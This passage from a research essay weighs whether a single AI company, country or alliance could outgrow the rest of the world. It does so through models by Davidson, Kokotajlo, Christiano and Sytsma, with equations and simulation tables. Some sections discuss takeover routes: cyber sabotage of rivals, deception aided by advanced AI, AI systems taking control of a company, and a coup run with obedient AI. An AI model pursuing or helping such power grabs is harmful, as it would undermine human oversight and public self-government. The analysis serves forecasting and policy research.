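Hanson has also suggested a test of whether AI progress comes in unusually large steps. If it does, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. Citations follow nearly the same pattern in most disciplines, and he expects the same of AI. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change estimates of the usual size. But the citation test could miss a sudden result that comes from combining many small advances, as the atomic bomb did.

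The record since 2008 partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts one at a time, while Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is the ability to learn. Language models do learn, and the transformer was a major insight. But it gave Google no lasting lead, because other companies built their businesses on it after Google published it. Yudkowsky also expected a well-designed AI to need little data and computing power. Today's developers need enormous amounts of both, so they depend heavily on suppliers and investors.

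In 2023 Hanson put the chance of a scenario like Yudkowsky's at much less than 1%. He reasoned that it is rare for a single advance to be very large, for one technology to improve many abilities at once, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long, so all three together should be rarer still. The scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so his estimate for a runaway lead alone would presumably be higher.

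### Six months at ten times the pace

A project might pull ahead even if progress stayed gradual. A lead of a few months is worth more when everything moves faster, because

lead in years of ordinary progress = lead in calendar years × speed-up

At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead contains five years of ordinary progress.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued from this relationship in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He started from Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Even then, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

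He argues from military history that a thirty-year lead is usually enough to dominate. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships arrived. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If history runs 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and at 100 times as fast, about four months should be enough.

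The comparison probably overstates what a lead in technology can do by itself. A German army sent back to 1910 would soon run short of fuel, spare parts and imports that the world of 1910 could not supply. A company thirty years ahead is also much weaker than a country thirty years ahead, because it has no army and depends on an economy that is no more advanced than anyone else's.

Kokotajlo also overstates how much progress a lead represents. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to equal thirty years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as normal.

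### Secrets and a mistake about time

A project could outpace everyone else without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined, if it used others' discoveries and kept its own secret. Suppose ten companies each make 10 discoveries a year. Nine share theirs with everyone, but the tenth keeps its own secret. Each of the nine can use 90 new discoveries a year, while the tenth can use 100. Its lead grows every year as long as its discoveries stay secret.

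Kokotajlo thinks a small project could keep its secrets long enough to outpace everyone else. Leaks and spying depend on people, so they won't speed up 10 or 100 times just because research does. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own bomb.

He later found a mistake in this argument, which assumed that a lead measured in calendar time would not shrink as progress sped up. That is true if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart likewise stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, though the distance between them grows. But if most ideas are public, the followers speed up mainly by using those ideas, and the lead in calendar time shrinks.

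Suppose the secretive company among the ten has built up 90 private ideas, which is a one-year lead because its rivals gain 90 ideas a year. Everyone then starts working ten times as fast. The rivals now gain 900 ideas a year, so the same 90 secrets are a lead of only five weeks. After a year at the new pace, the company has 190 secrets and an eleven-week lead, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. Measured in ordinary progress, the lead has roughly doubled, whereas Kokotajlo's original reasoning would have made it ten times as large.

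A thirty-year lead would require 2,700 private ideas. Collecting them would take the company 26 more years at ten times the normal pace, or 2.6 years at a hundred times. Progress near the top of Kokotajlo's range could therefore still support his conclusion, provided the company kept its secrets throughout and its rivals never made the same discoveries. Kokotajlo now accepts that his original argument was wrong, though he still thinks a decisive advantage is more likely with AI than it was in the past.

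### What a leader loses by not trading

Christiano mainly objects that a company that refuses to sell its technology gives up the income it needs to stay ahead. Companies let others use their inventions in exchange for money, which they spend on further inventions. A leader that kept everything to itself would still have to buy chips, electricity and other firms' technology, but it would have less to spend than competitors that traded. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could grow faster by selling products.

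Kokotajlo answers that investors can support a project for years. In 2019 the AI laboratory DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered. Anthropic and OpenAI have since raised far larger sums while spending more than they earn. But a fast-growing economy makes this harder. If a secretive project starts with twice its rival's budget and stays at that level, while the rival triples its budget every year by selling AI, the project will have less than a quarter of the rival's budget after two years. To keep up, it would need new investors, or its original ones would have to become much richer too.

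A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project. A company could sell its AI's services without revealing how the system works, as Google has long done with its search engine. It might also forbid customers to use those services for AI research. Competitors could still train their models to imitate its AI's answers, so these measures would only slow copying.

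Christiano also doubts that a small project could obtain enough computing power. To have more than everyone else combined, it would need a large share of the world's spending, and by then it would look more like a coalition of states than a small project. If it had more than any single competitor but only a small part of the total, that would be enough only if computing power were far more valuable in one place than spread among many owners. Investors could then make vast profits by combining their chips, and it would be an enormous market failure if they didn't. Christiano doesn't rule out such a failure but thinks anyone who predicts one should explain why it would happen.

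Capital might take months to move to its best use if competition law blocked a merger or investors could not tell how good a secretive company's AI was. A delay of several years is harder to explain this way, because a company with visibly superior products would attract money and imitators.

Competitors might also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be difficult because AI progress depends on rare, talented people who talk face to face, and because the leader could use whatever the coalition published. Christiano thinks that computing power, energy and data matter more, and that ordinary trade already combines these without a formal alliance.

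Christiano's objection applies to companies. He accepts that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen in less and less time as progress speeds up.

### One company against $400 trillion

In an appendix to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson considers what a company would have to do to outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else, improving its software very quickly, and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It could buy that many chips if its demonstrations attracted more investment or if it could earn more from each chip. It would then control almost all of the world's useful mental labour.

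A company with the most advanced AI would still lack factories, machines and robots. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, and the company would have to acquire more than that before another developer caught up. It couldn't simply buy that much, even if it spent $1 trillion a year, which is more than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026.

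The company would therefore need equipment that could make more equipment. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left before it loses its lead. The number of doublings it needs is

log₂(400 / 1) ≈ 8.6

Nine doublings would take the project's capital from $1 trillion to $512 trillion, so it would have to double about once a month. The table shows how long this would take for different starting amounts and doubling rates, if the rest of the world's capital stays the same.

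| Capital at the start | Doublings needed | If it doubles every month | Every three months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 12.0 | 12 months | 3.0 years | 12 years |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 months | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 5.3 months | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |

Davidson concludes that a company with AGI, by which he means AI that can do both mental and physical work, could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world but probably wouldn't. He estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need more than eight years to do so, and no developer has had a lead of even one year.

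He now thinks the calculation should start after a software intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that a strong research feedback loop could cause. By then the company's AI would be far beyond AGI and might design much better factories and robots, so he considers both a faster doubling time and the company's success more plausible than he did at first.

To double in size every month, the company would need each dollar of its equipment to produce another dollar's worth of equipment in that time. A dollar of equipment in a rich country now yields about 35 cents of output a year. The company's equipment would have to be more than twenty times as productive, even if everything it made went into further growth. Mines, smelters and power stations would have to expand as fast as the factories they supply.

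The $400 trillion target could also rise or fall. If the rest of the world used weaker AI to double its own capital every year, a company that doubled its capital every month would need 9.4 months to catch up, slightly longer than its lead. But much of today's equipment might be of little use in an economy run by robots. If only a tenth of it were still useful, the company would need to match $40 trillion, and could do so within nine months by doubling its capital about every seven weeks.

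### What could stop the company

The company's plan depends on nobody copying its work during those months. A company has some advantages over a country here, since its managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival, while a country's firms compete to sell abroad. How fast others can copy also depends on how good their own AI is. Suppose the leader's research runs at 100 times the normal pace, and a human team would need a year to reverse-engineer one of its products. By the time the team finished, the product would be a century out of date. A rival whose AI worked at 20 times the human pace would finish in 18 days and be about five years behind. A rival with weaker AI could therefore follow the leader at a distance, and could catch up if progress in the leader's software slowed.

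Chips are a more immediate obstacle because other companies already own most of the existing ones or have contracts to use them. A leader with better software could outbid its rivals for new ones, but chipmakers have reason to keep several customers. If rivals kept enough chips to automate their own research, the leader would lose its monopoly before it had built its factories.

Suppliers could also demand a large share of the gains. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips. If the leading AI developer wanted ASML's help to improve them, ASML could demand most of the profits and, if refused, wait six months to work with the second-best developer. Hanson expects this kind of dependence between firms to spread the winner's gains. The developer could try to buy ASML, or persuade ASML's suppliers to sell to it instead, but building comparable machines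 would probably still take many months, which is most or all of the lead in Davidson's example.

Governments have the means and a strong motive to intervene. Industrial strength on this scale could become military strength, so Davidson expects any government to see a threat to national security. A company might be able to hide its progress in software, but not trillions of dollars' worth of new factories. While it built them, it would have to fight competition law in court and lobby hard against regulation. It could also try to make the government depend on its services, though that dependence would give the government more reason to take control of the company. Hanson warned Yudkowsky that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI that could take over the world as an act of war, even if its designers meant well.

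Each of these obstacles only has to delay the company by a few months for another developer to catch up, and the company would have to overcome all of them at once. On present evidence, a small company is very unlikely to outgrow the world through production alone. This conclusion would be less secure if AI could design machines that double in number within weeks, because the company would then need only a short period of secrecy and official hesitation.

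### Power without half the world's output

An actor that produced more than half of world output could probably dominate, but much less might be enough. Many small groups in history have gained control of large organisations or countries without first becoming richer than them. Kokotajlo points out that small, technologically advanced nations repeatedly defeated much larger empires during the colonial period.

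A military lead can cost less than a lead in economic output. The United States built the first atomic bombs for well under half of Anthropic's current run rate, even after adjusting for inflation. But it also had bombers to deliver them, and the bases and armed forces to use the advantage they gave. A company that invented a superior weapon would usually have none of these, and its host government could seize its laboratories. A modest advance in military AI would be worth far more to a state with a large arsenal than to the company that made it.

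A leader could also use cyber attacks to disrupt its rivals' research, which would lengthen its lead without producing anything. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* mentions sabotage as one way to protect a monopoly on frontier AI. Sabotage can delay competitors, but it doesn't give the attacker the power to govern anyone. Rivals could respond by keeping their most important work on isolated computers, and if investigators traced an attack to the leader, governments would have a reason to shut it down.

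Political influence is the most plausible route for a small actor, because it could turn the state from an obstacle into a source of power. When Kokotajlo describes a company taking over, he has in mind lobbying, activism and deception aided by advanced AI, rather than a war against the American government. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken control of the company. Davidson raises the possibility of a small group staging a coup and then using obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. Such a group would no longer need millions of officials, soldiers and workers to cooperate, a need that has limited earlier rulers.

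This route depends much less on how fast factories can multiply, so Davidson's calculation is little help in estimating its likelihood. The route depends on how persuasive the AI is, how closely other institutions watch the company and whether rivals have comparable systems to help them resist. If a project won control of a large state, it would gain territory, armed forces and the power to tax, and would no longer be a small actor. It would still face other countries with their own AI.

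## Whether a leading country or bloc could pull away for good

A large country already has much of what a company would have to build from scratch, including factories, power stations, armed forces and the power to tax. The United States also starts with about a quarter of world output, a far larger share than any company has. A country or alliance that led in AI might therefore keep moving further ahead even if no company could. That would depend mostly on how fast others copied its technology and how much its early gains helped it make further ones.

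### How accelerating growth widens a lead

The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same constant percentage rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers what would happen if growth became superexponential, as it might once an economy can turn extra output into extra workers. Tom Davidson gives each country the same equation and a different starting size:

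Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. The table starts with economies of size 2 and 1 and sets k at 0.01.

| Period | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
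| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 98% |

The smaller economy follows the same path 50 periods later. That delay stays constant, but the gap in size widens because growth accelerates. At 3% growth, for example, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubled every two years, those 14 years would contain seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large as the follower. Under the equation, the larger economy's output becomes infinite in period 50, so some limit would have to slow its growth before then.

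The result depends on the assumption that each country's growth comes only from its own output. Large countries don't generally grow faster than small ones today, partly because small ones can trade with other countries and learn from them.

### Trade and the 50% line

When countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading group matters more than the size of any one member. Suppose the United States has an output of 1 and the other countries, which trade with one another, have 3. With the same equation and k, the American share falls from 25% to 10% in 25 periods. Davidson therefore sets the threshold for dominance at half of world output, though allies can help a country reach it. A leader that could do without the others could also demand better terms if it chose to keep trading.

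Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output above 50%. Britain's share rose about eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the US share to about 70%. China might also pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced systems required a huge industrial expansion.

The British comparison only weakly supports this. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, but more than half of that period came before the first modern factories. The rise was also only seven percentage points, whereas the United States would have to gain about 45.

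An alliance would start closer to dominating the world economy than a single country would. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries puts their share well under half, and that measure may be the better guide to how much each side could build.

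A country or bloc with more than half of world output would still need goods from outside it. No country can make advanced chips alone, and without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print them. Davidson considers a case in which trade stops and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual withdrawal from trade is more plausible, because the leader's output would then never have to fall.

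This answer depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of its production, while the others lose only a third because they can still trade among themselves. The leader's share drops to 43%, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow it. A country would have to replace its most important foreign suppliers before it could safely cut them off.

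### Why others could keep up by copying

Davidson finds the objection that rivals can copy the leader most convincing. Copying has kept AI developers' leads short so far. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer questions, which made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart.

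Production might spread abroad. An American lead in AI would give the United States abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are elsewhere. It might therefore be most profitable to use American AI to guide workers in Germany in making robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would build the next generation of robots in Germany too, and the German government could tax them.

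It is less clear who would profit from this. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gain, but if several competed for the work, German manufacturers might keep most of the gain. American companies might also use their profits to buy factories abroad, or instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy American products. Davidson leaves these possibilities open.

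To stop a technology from spreading, a government would have to block sales that make its own citizens richer. When an American firm sells a new technology to a German firm, both benefit. People in Germany also learn something about how to make the technology, but the American firm has no reason to count that against the deal. If the US government banned such sales, Chinese AI companies could take the customers.

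In early 2026, the United States was promoting exports of its technology while restricting exports of advanced AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US Council of Economic Advisers, describes technology exports as part of a plan to achieve global dominance. Exporting technology brings in customers and income but helps foreign economies grow, while restricting chip exports gives up income to slow rivals down.

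Davidson sees two ways a country might make the necessary effort. A small group that had seized power and ran the country with obedient AI could block any sale it disliked. More likely, the United States and its allies could extend their chip controls to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc. If the United States tried to outgrow other democracies, it would face much more resistance at home, because doing so would make Americans poorer in the short run and conflict with values many of them hold.

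### Later splits and resources in space

If a bloc outgrew everyone else, its members would see that some of them could later outgrow the rest in the same way. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of world output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can eventually make the other 49 economically irrelevant. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

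Davidson gives several reasons why this might not stop them. Some groups take the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might make it possible to enforce a promise never to split. A shared ideology such as democracy could justify excluding outsiders without giving the group a reason to split later. A single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons the most convincing.

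Only the ideological reason would help an alliance of democracies, because no government stands above its members. The United States produces about half of such an alliance's output, so once countries outside the alliance had fallen behind, it would be nearly large enough to outgrow its own allies. Those allies would have good reason to want guarantees before joining.

A leader could also make its lead permanent by taking control of resources that nobody owns yet. Without new resources, it would eventually approach the limits of technology and stop growing, and others would catch up. But only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Collecting all of it could raise output a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, if materials were not a limit. If the leader held 90% of world output when it expanded into space and took 90% of the solar system's energy, it would keep its advantage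 even after everyone had the same technology.

In that example, expansion leaves the leader's share unchanged. A country with 60% of world output could gain a larger share only if being first let it take far more than 60% of the new resources. Davidson considers this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. Rivals that anticipated it would also have strong reason to resist.

He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He also deliberately leaves out military responses, which could matter a great deal. The American economy is already many times larger than Russia's or North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either country because both have nuclear weapons.

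### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's equation describes each economy as a single number. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma divides a lead into parts so that we can ask which ones rivals can erode. The model measures three gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their AI technology, how widely their economies use it (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means they are equal and 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's.

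After the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

These symbols have different meanings from those in the research feedback equation. Here β measures how much developers learn from wider use of AI, ρ how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ how much extra income goes into hardware. Each of the three λ terms is the rate at which one gap would grow or shrink on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. For example, a λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive λx means research feedback is strong enough to widen the technology gap by itself.

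A lead can grow even when every λ is negative. Wider use improves the leader's technology, and the better technology then encourages still wider use. If hardware is plentiful, this loop overcomes imitation when

β × ρ > λx × λz

Sytsma illustrates this with a "development flywheel" case, where β and ρ are both 0.9 and every λ is −0.2. The loop's strength is 0.81, far above the threshold of 0.04. If the technology and deployment gaps start out equal, imitation shrinks each by 20% a year while the other gap adds 90%, so both grow at a net rate of 70% a year. A twofold lead becomes fourfold after one year and sixteenfold after two.

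In the "scaling wall" case, AI progress stalls and others soon catch up. Here β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and each λ is −0.25, so the product of β and ρ is 0.005, while the product of the two λs is 0.0625. The logarithmic gaps eventually halve about every four years.

### How a hardware shortage can protect the leader

A country can't use more AI than its chips, data centres and power supply allow. When hardware is scarce, the deployment gap can't stay wider than the hardware gap, which might seem to help the follower. But a richer leader can buy more of the scarce hardware, use more AI, learn from that use and become richer still. If investment responds quickly to productivity, this reinvestment loop sustains itself when

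β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The table applies both conditions to three of Sytsma's cases.

| Case | β × ρ | λx × λz | Lead with plentiful hardware | β × μ | λx × (λh + μ) | Lead with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 | 0.02 | Grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Grows | 0.01 | 0.015 | Shrinks slowly |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Shrinks | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Shrinks |

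A shortage restrains the leader in the middle case, where its advantage would otherwise grow. In the flywheel case, it only slows the leader down. The logarithmic gap still doubles, but about every four and a half years instead of every year, and the follower falls too far behind to compete for hardware. If the leader had 100 times the follower's income and spent a tenth of it on hardware, its hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

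This loop can work even if both sides have equally good AI models. In a summary of the study, Sytsma observes that DeepSeek's success narrowed the gap in models but not in infrastructure or use. The loop could also favour China, which is good at building infrastructure and using technology on a large scale. Controls that kept China from the best models might not stop it from gaining an advantage this way.

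### What the simulations found

To cover a wide range of possible futures, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time over 20 years with inputs drawn at random. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The longest head start made the leader about seven times as strong as the follower in technology, deployment and hardware. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

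Sytsma uses a hundredfold income gap within 20 years as the benchmark for an extreme lead. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach it.

| Head start | Lead dies away, fast investment | Lead dies away, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
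| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead fades, but it makes an extreme lead more common. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but stayed below a hundredfold. Many of those leads were modest, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

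In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λx was positive, so technology was reinforcing itself. Of the other 82 runs, the reinvestment loop produced 80 and the flywheel two, because growing use of AI usually ran into a hardware shortage first. Sytsma reports that runs with self-reinforcing technology took a median of about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap, though some took only three. Runs without it took a median of about 14.5 years.

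Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. One, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely third countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

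| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When the technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early and much less often if it began late. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. That seems right for these runs but less so for the others. In those, strong denial worked far better than weak denial, and almost equally well across a range of early starting points.

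A follower might find it hard to carry out such a policy. If the two blocs have equal populations, a fivefold income gap means the leader already produces 83% of their combined output, far past Davidson's 50% line. The follower could deny the leader hardware only by controlling something essential that the leader couldn't make or buy elsewhere. Today's chip controls are mostly the policy of the United States, which is a leader in AI, not a follower.

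### How far the assumptions decide the results

The shares of runs are not probabilities, because Sytsma had to choose many of the ranges without evidence. The most important choice was to spread λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five in eight runs assume from the start that technology is self-reinforcing. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who thought self-reinforcing technology unlikely would get a much lower overall figure from the same model.

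The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, then assumes that half of that progress matters for technology as a whole and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting lead. On these assumptions, the leader's technology grows faster than the follower's by about 0.53 a year in logarithms. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so a value near 0.5 produces that growth only when the gap is 1 in logarithms, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the lead grows faster than the estimates imply.

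Sytsma drew β and ρ uniformly from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that there is no empirical precedent for either. Whether the reinvestment loop can sustain itself depends largely on the range chosen for β. With the other inputs at the middle of their ranges and λx at −0.15, the loop sustains itself only if β is above about 0.53, as it is in nearly half of the draws. If β were capped at 0.2, no draw would meet that threshold. Evidence from today's AI companies suggests a low β, since Korinek and Vipra found that learning from users was not the main source of better models. β could be higher if AI began to learn from long projects in factories, hospitals and laboratories.

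Like RAND's Agent World, the model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a lead could still compound. But as long as people remain important to production, using more AI would add less to output, and the income gap could take longer to open.

The main model also does not let followers catch up faster as they fall further behind, although a larger gap leaves them more to copy. Sytsma notes that including this effect could turn an endlessly growing lead into a very large but stable one. The model omits third countries, which could buy from both sides or ally with the weaker one. It is most useful for identifying what to measure, above all how much a country's AI improves through use and how quickly others can match it.

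### What happened after the Industrial Revolution

The one great precedent for a group of countries pulling away is what historians call the Great Divergence. China and India together produced about half of world output until the early nineteenth century, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*. Factories then transformed Europe and North America. Silicon Canals gives the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of shares of world output.

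| Region | Share of world output, 1820 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 23.6% | 33.5% |
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1.9% | 21.7% |
| Asia without Japan | 56.2% | 21.9% |

The earlier column is approximate. Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's pre-1870 figures contain a lot of "guesstimation".

By 1913 the two Western groups together had 55% of world output, which is above Davidson's threshold, but they did not permanently outgrow the rest of the world. The countries in these groups were rivals rather than a bloc, and many were at war with one another the following year. Their growth was also roughly exponential, so a majority share gave them no automatic advantage. Over the past 25 years, the richest countries have grown more slowly than many developing ones. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that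 the European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025.

Britain's early lead over its neighbours also faded, despite its attempts to keep its textile technology at home. Germany's growth kept accelerating long after Britain had industrialised. Maddison's estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* imply that the German economy grew by about 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820, 2.0% from 1820 to 1870 and 2.8% from 1870 to 1913.

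Other countries took far longer to catch up, or never did. China's share of world output fell from a third in 1820 to a twentieth in 1952. Over roughly the twentieth century, average incomes quadrupled in the United States and Europe but doubled in sub-Saharan Africa, according to The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet*, while Japan's rose more than any other country's. By 2022, income per person was about 90% of the American level in Japan and South Korea, 37% in China and 13% in India. Diffusion could therefore raise incomes a great deal, but a country could miss most of its benefits for generations.

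Private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States between 2013 and 2024, about nine times as much as in the European Union. European firms can still benefit by buying American AI, but the investment gap leaves Europe more dependent on continued access to it.

Slow copying would leave followers much further behind if AI made growth explosive. When the leader grows by 2% a year, its income is 2.7 times that of a country 50 years behind. At 30% a year, a delay of less than four years produces the same gap. Followers would have to copy about 13 times as fast as before to keep the gap from widening. They might manage that with AI nearly as good as the leader's, so losing access to recent models and chips could set them back more than losing access to any finished product.
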